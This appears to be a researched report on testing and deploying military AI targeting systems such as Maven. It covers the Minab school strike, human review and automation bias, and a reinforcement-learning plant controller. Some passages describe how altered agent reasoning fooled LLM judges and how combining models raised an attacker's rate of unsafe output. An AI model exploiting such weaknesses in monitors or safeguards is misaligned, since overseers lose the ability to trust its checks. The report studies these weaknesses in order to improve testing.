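In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of the surrounding sea for a group of warships, using radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. When it detects a gap in the map, it decides which sensors to query. It may query different sensors in a storm, so if the map gets worse, testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the change of sensors was responsible. The agent also tries to fill only the gaps it has identified itself.

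The agent keeps its memory when one watch hands over to the next. That memory stores sensor reports and the agent's own inferences without labelling which is which. A relieving officer might take a ship's supposed hostility for a sensor report when it was only the agent's guess two days earlier. The usual rules don't require a new test because the software hasn't changed, but the agent now works from a memory that didn't exist when testers examined it. Freezing the memory would keep the test results relevant, but would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

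### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how such a system will behave in service. They set out ten narrower claims and argue that evidence could support claims like these if the methods mature.

The most basic claim is that the agent works within a stated role and set of conditions. An owner might claim only that the agent drafts target nominations for fixed buildings in one region, using a list of approved sources. Developers of self-driving cars make similar claims about roads, speeds and weather. The review warns that a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy is trying to change it.

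Another claim is that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right. An agent may correctly identify an ammunition store after relying on a report about the building next door. Scoring every step would expose the mistake but takes a lot of labour, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. The review cites an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. It recommends using such judges to explore and sort results, but advises against relying on them for certification.

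A third possible claim is that ordinary software will block certain actions before they happen. Such software can block a target nomination that lacks a named officer's authorisation, but it cannot enforce "follow the commander's intent", because nobody has written that intent as a precise rule.

Testers may also be able to measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs by starting it many times with the same task, tools and memory and recording the spread of results. Later behaviour outside that spread would be a warning that something had changed. A single success is weak evidence that the agent can complete a long task reliably. If each of 20 steps works 98 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds only 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, of the time. Testers need to measure the whole task instead of relying on this calculation, because each of an agent's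 steps uses the output of the last and so the steps aren't independent.

Combining agents creates further risk. In one experiment cited in the review, an attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by using both together. The experiment did not involve military software, but it is good evidence against approving a group of agents solely because each has passed its own test.

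Some of the necessary evidence will appear only once the system is in service. The review therefore suggests that approval should expire under stated conditions, and that a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One check would be to keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, occasionally give it a sample of live tasks, and compare its results with the working version's. A growing difference would show that the evidence used for approval was going out of date, but not which version was right.

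The paper acknowledges several limits. It uses public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It mostly infers the weaknesses from the properties of agents and the test methods rather than measuring them by running military agents. Many of the proposed remedies come from civilian fields and remain untested in military headquarters. The paper also leaves out methods for showing that a human operator can supervise an agent. I find its case strongest on memory and changing connections, where the flaw in the usual retesting rule is plain without an experiment.

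### When the language model changes

Replacing the language model in Maven is a declared change. Tests of the map, the data feeds and the access rules remain useful afterwards, but the old model's error rates don't apply to the new one, as is also the case after retraining.

A new model can make different errors from the old one even if their scores are equal. If each makes errors in 50 of 1,000 intelligence summaries, they could fail on entirely different ones, so that 100 summaries change from right to wrong or the reverse. Analysts who had learned to double-check grid references, for example, might now need to check dates. Instructions that engineers refined for the old model may also work less well with the new one. A sensible test would run both models on the same past cases and have people mark the errors without knowing which model wrote each summary, then repeat the trial with the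 full system and its users.

Measuring error rates takes time, but US policy since 2025 has favored faster deployment and a smaller independent testing staff. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In May 2025 he ordered cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether military systems work under realistic conditions. He limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size.

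The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that rushing untested AI into service could produce unsafe systems and excessive harm to civilians, as Wilkins reports in *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. Hegseth defended the cuts in his memorandum, saying that the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and that this slowed the delivery of good equipment. The Army, Navy and Air Force also have their own test organisations, so the Pentagon can still run trials. But those organisations belong to the services that want the equipment, and the cuts left fewer people outside the services to question the results.

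### What happened in Somalia

Even a well-run test does not show whether the software makes war safer or more dangerous for civilians. The monitoring group Airwars tried to answer that question using recorded deaths. Maven reached American special forces at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, a date that Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, takes from Manson's book. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

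| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself that the risk increased, because a gap of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four if the risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent.

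Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but American policy was also changing. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. The War Horse reports that in 2016 the Obama administration had allowed strikes to protect American and African troops fighting al-Shabab. Both the 2016 change and Trump's declaration fall within Airwars' "before" period, so that period doesn't only cover strikes under the old rules.

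The death counts are disputed as well. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the command had confirmed six deaths by 2026, while Airwars estimated as many as 170. Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. The command accepts responsibility only when a preponderance of the evidence supports it, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. After reports that strikes in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians, the command found that the available information did not meet this standard, and it did not say whether its staff had interviewed any witnesses.

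Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. They also don't support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

A stronger study would compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in similar places. That requires a record of which strikes used it. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student (Airwars, 2026). A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about AI's role, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether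 it had used AI in specific strikes.

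## Keeping human review of targets effective

When critics raise the error rates of targeting software, armed forces usually reply that a person reviews every recommendation. The protection this gives depends on the conditions in which that person works.

### What a reviewer needs

An officer reviewing a target recommended by software needs time to read the file beyond its summary and the authority to hold the target back without first proving that it is harmless. She also needs information that the software didn't supply, such as a photograph taken that week or a local business directory. If the software lists a vegetable warehouse as a probable ammunition store, an officer who has only the software's file can study it for two hours and still miss the error.

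The reviewer also needs a reason to doubt an entry. If the first 200 she checked were correct, the next one will probably look correct too. Showing the date of each piece of evidence would help, because "last confirmed in 2013" is more likely than "confirmed" to make her ask whether the entry is still correct.

A headquarters can't tell from its rejection rate whether reviewers have what they need. A very low rate could mean that the list is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Airport security managers face the same problem, and they test their staff by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images. A headquarters could similarly plant entries that it knows to be wrong, with a software block to keep them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers caught 24 of 30, their estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from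 61 to 92 per cent.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds even states that are not party to the protocol, such as the United States. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, commanders must also take feasible precautions to verify targets.

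More checking is feasible when there is more time. A unit under fire may have two minutes to identify a building, while planners choosing targets for the first day of a war their own side will start can take much longer. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, draws this distinction in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. She considers haste harder to excuse when targets are planned in advance, especially when the attacker chose to begin the operation.

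The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not being used for military action. This rule doesn't help when an officer sees an undisputed label of "naval facility" and so has no doubt.

The law doesn't forbid planners from using software to verify targets, but a person's approval doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to verify. Compliance depends on what people did to find out what the building was.

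### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice in a military identification task. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' overconfidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

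If the same pattern holds among soldiers, a short introductory course could move them from mild distrust to excessive trust. However, the participants were members of the public with no training in target identification.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which volunteers looked at briefly displayed images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The robot's opinion contained no information, so volunteers were wrong to defer to it even when the new answer happened to be right.

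A civilian experiment from 2025 suggests that screen design also affects how well people catch an AI system's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, while payment for good performance had no consistent effect. A targeting program may let reviewers approve a target with one click but require a written explanation to reject it. A commander who wants honest review should make approval and rejection equally easy, and could ask for the explanation later.

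None of these experiments observed trained targeting staff at work, who have more skill but also face deadlines and pressure from superiors. Combat provides some evidence that training alone doesn't remove the problem. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust it.

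### How a school became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, also published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and on more than two dozen other unnamed people who described targeting procedures or gave background. Many later articles retell this investigation, so they are not independent confirmation of it. Anyone can check the satellite images of the site, but the account of what happened inside the American headquarters depends almost entirely on the unnamed officials.

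The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American records still classified the site as a Guard facility because nobody had updated them.

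An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to MIDB, the main military intelligence database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

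Before the war, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff loaded the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven with other potential targets. It came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to settle the target list. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists, which included checking how each target served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. This doesn't establish how long anyone spent on the Minab file.

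Some people at Central Command thought Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often develop a different understanding of what such tools do.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. These teams map the civilians around a target, estimate who will be present and look for less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was routine but not mandatory. The Biden administration had built up the teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth cut them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials blamed the lack of a review on the cuts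 and on a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. They did not know whether a review would have exposed the error.

Targeting staff can also carry out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began it in this case.

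*The New York Times* reported in June, according to NDTV, that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown walls that were standing in 2017, and this discrepancy remains unexplained. The pictures may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or the changes may have been visible and staff failed to recognise them. Newer pictures would have solved a problem with the pictures themselves, but not necessarily a failure to recognise what they showed.

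### The death toll

Investigators have not agreed on a final count.

| Count of people killed | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg |
| At least 156 | The UN fact-finding mission, in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) |
| 168 | Iranian state media, in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* |
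| At least 175 | The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation |

Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a reprint of a UN report, says that about 120 of the dead were children. In March, six months before the UN mission published its figure, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed any figure.

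### Bad data or too much trust in software

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the strike to faulty human record-keeping, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound probably came from a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without newer information for comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt the listing. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so even a simple search might have revealed it.

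Earlier cases support this reading. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's current location. A CIA officer had doubted the target beforehand, but his warning didn't stop the attack. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Slow human review had already failed at Minab, where, The Decoder also reports, people had reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the database.

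Palantir's reply suggests the same thing. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first statement describes how responsibilities were supposed to be divided, but doesn't answer the officials' complaint that people in the headquarters had relied on Maven for something outside its intended role.

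The other reading is that the software left fewer chances to catch the old error. Software that prepares a target list in minutes lets a commander attack far more places on the first day. The people who used to spend hours on the list may have noticed odd entries, even if nobody had formally asked them to. If staff also believe the software checks for stale data, they have less reason to check for it themselves. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that relying too heavily on machine outputs could cut short critical human review. He was equally critical of the people involved, telling reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

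Both readings can be correct. Without the wrong classification, the school would probably never have reached Maven's list. Haste, misplaced trust and the missing civilian-harm review may explain why it stayed there. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger, because the walls are visible in photographs. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how likely a slower process was to catch the mistake. Albergotti's sources thought AI was unlikely to make this error, since a program can compare old and new images, but nobody has shown that anyone ran such a comparison on Minab.

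### The inquiries

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. More than 120 House Democrats asked him that month what part Maven had played, but the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the investigation was under way. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", and told Fox News on 14 July that he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened.

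On 17 September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in its strikes on a school in Minab and a sports complex in Lamerd, both hit on the same day. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It also found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

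The mission's finding on intended impact fits the anonymous officials' account that the missiles went where planners had sent them, but the planners were wrong about the building. According to YAC News, an advocacy outlet, the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite imagery, videos, munitions analysis and Iranian official statements. These sources are good evidence about the school and the weapons, but they can't show what an officer in Tampa saw on a Maven screen. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and Central Command denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

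The Pentagon's report could fill the gap. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A clause in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, which weakens the requirement.

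The elections passed with no sign of publication. On 22 November, the Russian regional news site 72news.ru still reported that the causes of the strike had not been disclosed. That month Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, including one that accuses him of dismantling safeguards for civilians that Congress had required, according to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*.

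### Checks added after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building serves military or civilian purposes. Central Command has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before it authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had missed.

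Maven still can't correct the main intelligence database. An analyst may therefore remove a school from today's target list while its old classification stays in the database used to prepare the next one.

The new checks could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose that 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are out of date (all the figures here are invented). Without a software check, attentive reviewers find 70 per cent of them, which leaves 6. If reviewers wrongly believe that the software checks for out-of-date entries, and so find only 20 per cent, 16 remain. With a real check that finds 80 per cent, only about 3 get through even if the reviewers are inattentive, and about 1 if they are attentive.

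The last two results assume that the software and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both work from the same old photograph, they will tend to miss the same schools, and the true number will be higher.

### How many reviewers a target list needs

The number of targets a headquarters can review depends partly on how many analysts it has and how long each review takes. Suppose it wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a proper review takes one analyst two hours. The reviews would take 2,000 hours of work, which would require about 83 analysts working 24 hours without a break, or 250 working one eight-hour shift each. The table shows the effect of shorter reviews.

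| Review time per target | Total hours for 1,000 targets | People working 24 hours without a break | People working one eight-hour shift each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 83 | 250 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 63 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 3 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row uses the time that one Israeli officer reported spending on each person whom Lavender had marked.

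These figures overstate how many reviewers are needed on the day of an attack, because planners prepare many targets long in advance. Eight or nine people could do the 2,000 hours of work over 30 working days. But work done in advance goes out of date, as it did in Minab, so someone has to recheck each file shortly before the attack. If that takes 15 minutes per target, rechecking the whole list would take another 250 hours, or about 31 people working one shift.

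Even at full strength, Central Command's civilian-harm team couldn't have reviewed the whole list at short notice. At two hours per target, ten people can review 40 targets a day, so 1,000 targets would take them 25 working days. One person would need 250. The cut therefore mattered most for work the team could have started weeks before the war.

### What a commander can change

**A slower tempo** gives the same staff more time for each target. The 83 people in the example, working eight hours each, could review 332 targets a day and finish the list in just over three days. But the enemy may move its weapons or fire them first, which the planners of the Iran attack wanted to prevent. A commander can reduce this risk by treating mobile and fixed targets differently. A missile launcher may leave within the hour, while a naval headquarters building will still be there the next day, although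 the people and equipment inside may have moved.

**A second source** helps if it is independent of the first. For Minab, a current photograph or an ordinary online map might have been enough, and some targeting experts want software to make such comparisons automatically. But new photographs take satellites and drones away from other work, and an enemy that knows public information is being checked can list a weapons store as a clinic. When sources conflict, the target should therefore be held for a person to examine, rather than removed automatically.

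**Date limits on data** are easy for ordinary software to enforce. A program can block any nomination whose newest evidence of a building's use is more than, say, a year old. The limit has to run from the date of the evidence. If it ran from the last time somebody opened the record, each earlier review of the Minab building would have reset it. Most of the targets the limit blocks will be valid. If 300 of 1,000 files are too old and 12 of those buildings have changed use, the limit delays 288 valid targets to stop 12 wrong ones. Updating all 300 files at two hours each takes 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour shifts.

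**Independent review** gives the decision to people who did not build the list and whose superiors will not judge them by the number of targets struck. They need access to information outside Maven and the power to hold a target back. This requires skilled staff, adds delay, and means letting more people see secret plans before a war. A commander whose civilian-harm team has shrunk to one person can still involve that person from the start and send them the fixed sites closest to homes and schools for review. At two hours per site, that person can review four a day, and the other targets get no independent review.

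## How learned controllers run industrial processes

Equipment in a plant that runs day and night needs its next adjustment within seconds or minutes, so people cannot approve each one, whereas a commander can delay acting on a target until someone has checked it. Engineers automated most of this work long before machine learning, so a learned controller has to improve on methods that plant operators already have and understand.

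### Keeping a tank half full

Imagine a tank that supplies the rest of a plant. The outflow rises and falls with demand, and a valve on the inlet has to keep the tank half full. The usual tool is a PID controller, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula. It starts from the error *e*, which is the target level minus the measured level, and sets the valve opening *u* to

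*u* = *u*₀ + *a* × *e* + *b* × ∫*e* d*t* + *c* × d*e*/d*t*,

where *u*₀ is the valve's normal opening and engineers choose *a*, *b* and *c* to suit the tank.

Suppose the level is 4 percentage points too low and *a* is 2 (all the figures for this tank are invented). The proportional term opens the valve 8 points further. If a permanent rise in outflow requires the valve to stay 10 points wider open, this term alone can supply those 10 points only while the level stays 5 points too low. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the level reaches the target. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, and it reduces the valve opening as the level rises towards the target. If the accumulated error is 20 point-minutes with *b* at 0.1, and the level is rising by one point a minute with *c* at 1, the three terms open the valve by 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 points.

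Long delays cause trouble for this method. If water takes several minutes to reach the tank, the controller goes on opening the valve in the meantime, and the level then overshoots. Model predictive control deals with this by using equations that describe the process. Say the tank is at 44 per cent, the target is 50, and water already in the pipe will bring the level to 48. A PID controller responds to a gap of 6 points, whereas a predictive controller calculates that only 2 are missing. At each step it searches for the series of valve moves that gives the lowest value of

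Σ (predicted level − target)² + *w* × Σ (valve move)²

over, for example, the next 20 minutes, while keeping the level and the valve within fixed limits. The weight *w* sets how strongly it avoids large moves. The controller makes only the first move in the series, measures the level again and makes a new plan. Engineers can include several valves in the same calculation, and the price of steam as well.

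Model predictive control is the best-known kind of advanced process control, which usually sets targets for the PID controllers that move the valves. Its weak point is its model of the process. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of control systems that supplied the ENEOS controller, says such methods cope poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw material and changes in machinery. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, put the typical set-up time at seven to eight months, including many tests in which engineers move a valve and record the response. They work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, which sell learned controllers as an alternative.

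### A controller that learns by trial

With reinforcement learning, most of the calculation happens before the controller goes into service. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a control action for every set of sensor readings. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) counts calculating in advance as an advantage over methods that solve an optimisation problem while the process runs, because that problem can become too large to solve in time when the outcomes are uncertain.

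Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, trained such a controller on real water tanks at Yokogawa. A pump sent water to the highest of three tanks, and the water ran down through the second to the lowest. The controller had to keep the level in the lowest tank at 30 per cent by adjusting the valve that fed the highest, so each adjustment affected that level only after a delay.

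The program received six readings: the three levels, two flow rates and the position of the valve. Every two seconds it could close the valve by 3 points or 1 point, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3 points. After each move it received the score

*R* = 0.1 × (30 − |*L* − 30|),

where *L* is the level of the lowest tank. It therefore earned 3 points at the target, 2 points at a level of 20 or 40 per cent, and nothing when the tank was empty.

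A program that considered only its next score would have no reason to open the valve, since the water takes time to arrive. Reinforcement learning therefore estimates the value *V* of each situation, which includes the scores that should follow from it:

*V*(now) = the highest expected value, over the possible moves, of *R* + γ*V*(next).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Opening the valve on an empty tank scores nothing immediately but leads to situations with a high value.

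Each trial began with an empty tank and lasted 200 moves, after which the program updated its policy. Thirty trials took about four hours. The researchers repeated the full training ten times for each of two versions and compared the results with those of a PID controller.

| Controller | Seconds until the level settled near the target | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 | 29.96% |
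| Learned, one set of readings per move | Did not settle reliably | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| Learned, four sets of readings per move | 82 | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The successful version learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30 per cent. The failed version used the same algorithm, score and tanks. It probably failed because its input was a single level reading instead of four in a row, and a single reading doesn't show which way the level is moving. An engineer had to choose the right inputs before the program could learn anything useful.

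The learned controller settled faster, but the PID controller then held the level closer to the target. The researchers tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method known for causing overshoot, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap in settling time.

### Why FKDPP needs few trials

Many reinforcement-learning methods need more trials than any plant could run, and even a detailed simulator may be too slow. In 2018, Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) to reduce the number of trials needed. The tank experiment used the method's predecessor, which came from robotics and lacked the "factorial" part.

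"Dynamic policy programming" is a method of updating a policy cautiously. After each trial, the program shifts its policy towards the moves with the highest predicted scores, but with a penalty for departing from the previous policy, so a few lucky or unlucky trials can't overturn what it learned from earlier ones. The "kernel" is a mathematical measure of similarity, which the program uses to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones in its data. This keeps the calculation manageable when there are many sensors.

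The "factorial" part deals with the growth in combinations as valves are added. Five possible moves on each of two valves make 25 combinations, but on ten valves they make nearly 9.8 million. If the program can treat the ten valves largely separately, it has only 50 options to evaluate. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant to test a close relative of FKDPP that splits up the moves this way.

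Yokogawa says that FKDPP typically learns stable control in about 30 trials, but that number excludes much of the work of deploying it. According to *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper from the same group, much of the time needed to set up such an algorithm goes into trying different settings for it. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan puts the time for a complete deployment at one to two years, most of which is unrelated to learning speed.

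### The column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which its plant at Yokkaichi in Japan separates from other hydrocarbons in a distillation column. The hydrocarbons have similar boiling points, so small disturbances matter, and a fluctuating liquid level in the column can make the butadiene less pure. The column gets its heat partly from steam, which costs money, and partly from a varying supply of waste heat from other processes. Rain and sudden changes in air temperature also disturb the column.

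Operators therefore had the competing aims of keeping the level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. They controlled all of this with two valves, which they adjusted by hand about every 15 minutes, day and night. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's published account of its customer's experience, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with PID and advanced process control.

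Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the column met its specifications most of the time under manual control, apart from occasional brief upsets. The possible gains were mainly savings in steam and labour. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company had avoided replacing controllers that already worked well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support, reports his talk.

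### From simulator to valves

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The engineers worked in four stages:

1. They built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and FKDPP learned a policy on it. No trial-and-error learning took place on the real column.
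2. They compared the policy's proposed moves with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked experienced operators whether the moves made sense. If they couldn't explain a move or see an energy benefit, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators read the proposed valve settings and typed in those they accepted.
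4. The controller then moved both valves itself, within limits set by fixed rules. The plant's alarms and its separate safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to ordinary operation.

Sakura's principle was that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

The companies have not published the formula for the score. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, considers the design of the score the key to the method. Gopalakrishnan says the general approach is to add points for movement towards the desired outcome, subtract points for movement away from it, and set boundaries that the controller may not cross. For this column, the score presumably combined the level with the use of waste heat, and someone had to decide how to weigh level error against steam use.

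The engineers also checked the controller against Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), an interview with another Yokogawa vice president. Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology at JSR, and Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project for Yokogawa, had both sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They therefore knew the requirements, but no outsiders carried out the check.

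### Thirty-five days, then four years

On 17 January 2022 the controller took over the two valves. The companies required at least 30 days entirely under its control for the test to count as a success. The controller ran for 35 days, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown on 21 February. The companies reported that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification.

Even after six months of reviewing the AI's advice, operators were sometimes uneasy about letting it run the column. Plant staff recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. An unfamiliar move may be a better way to run the column or the start of a fault, and an operator can't always tell which while it is happening.

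The controller went back into service after the shutdown and ran for about another year. Outside temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and the composition of the raw material changed daily. On 30 March 2023 ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced its formal adoption. By Sakura's talk in 2026, it had been in routine use for more than four years. He said there had been regular shutdowns in that time but no problems caused by the model.

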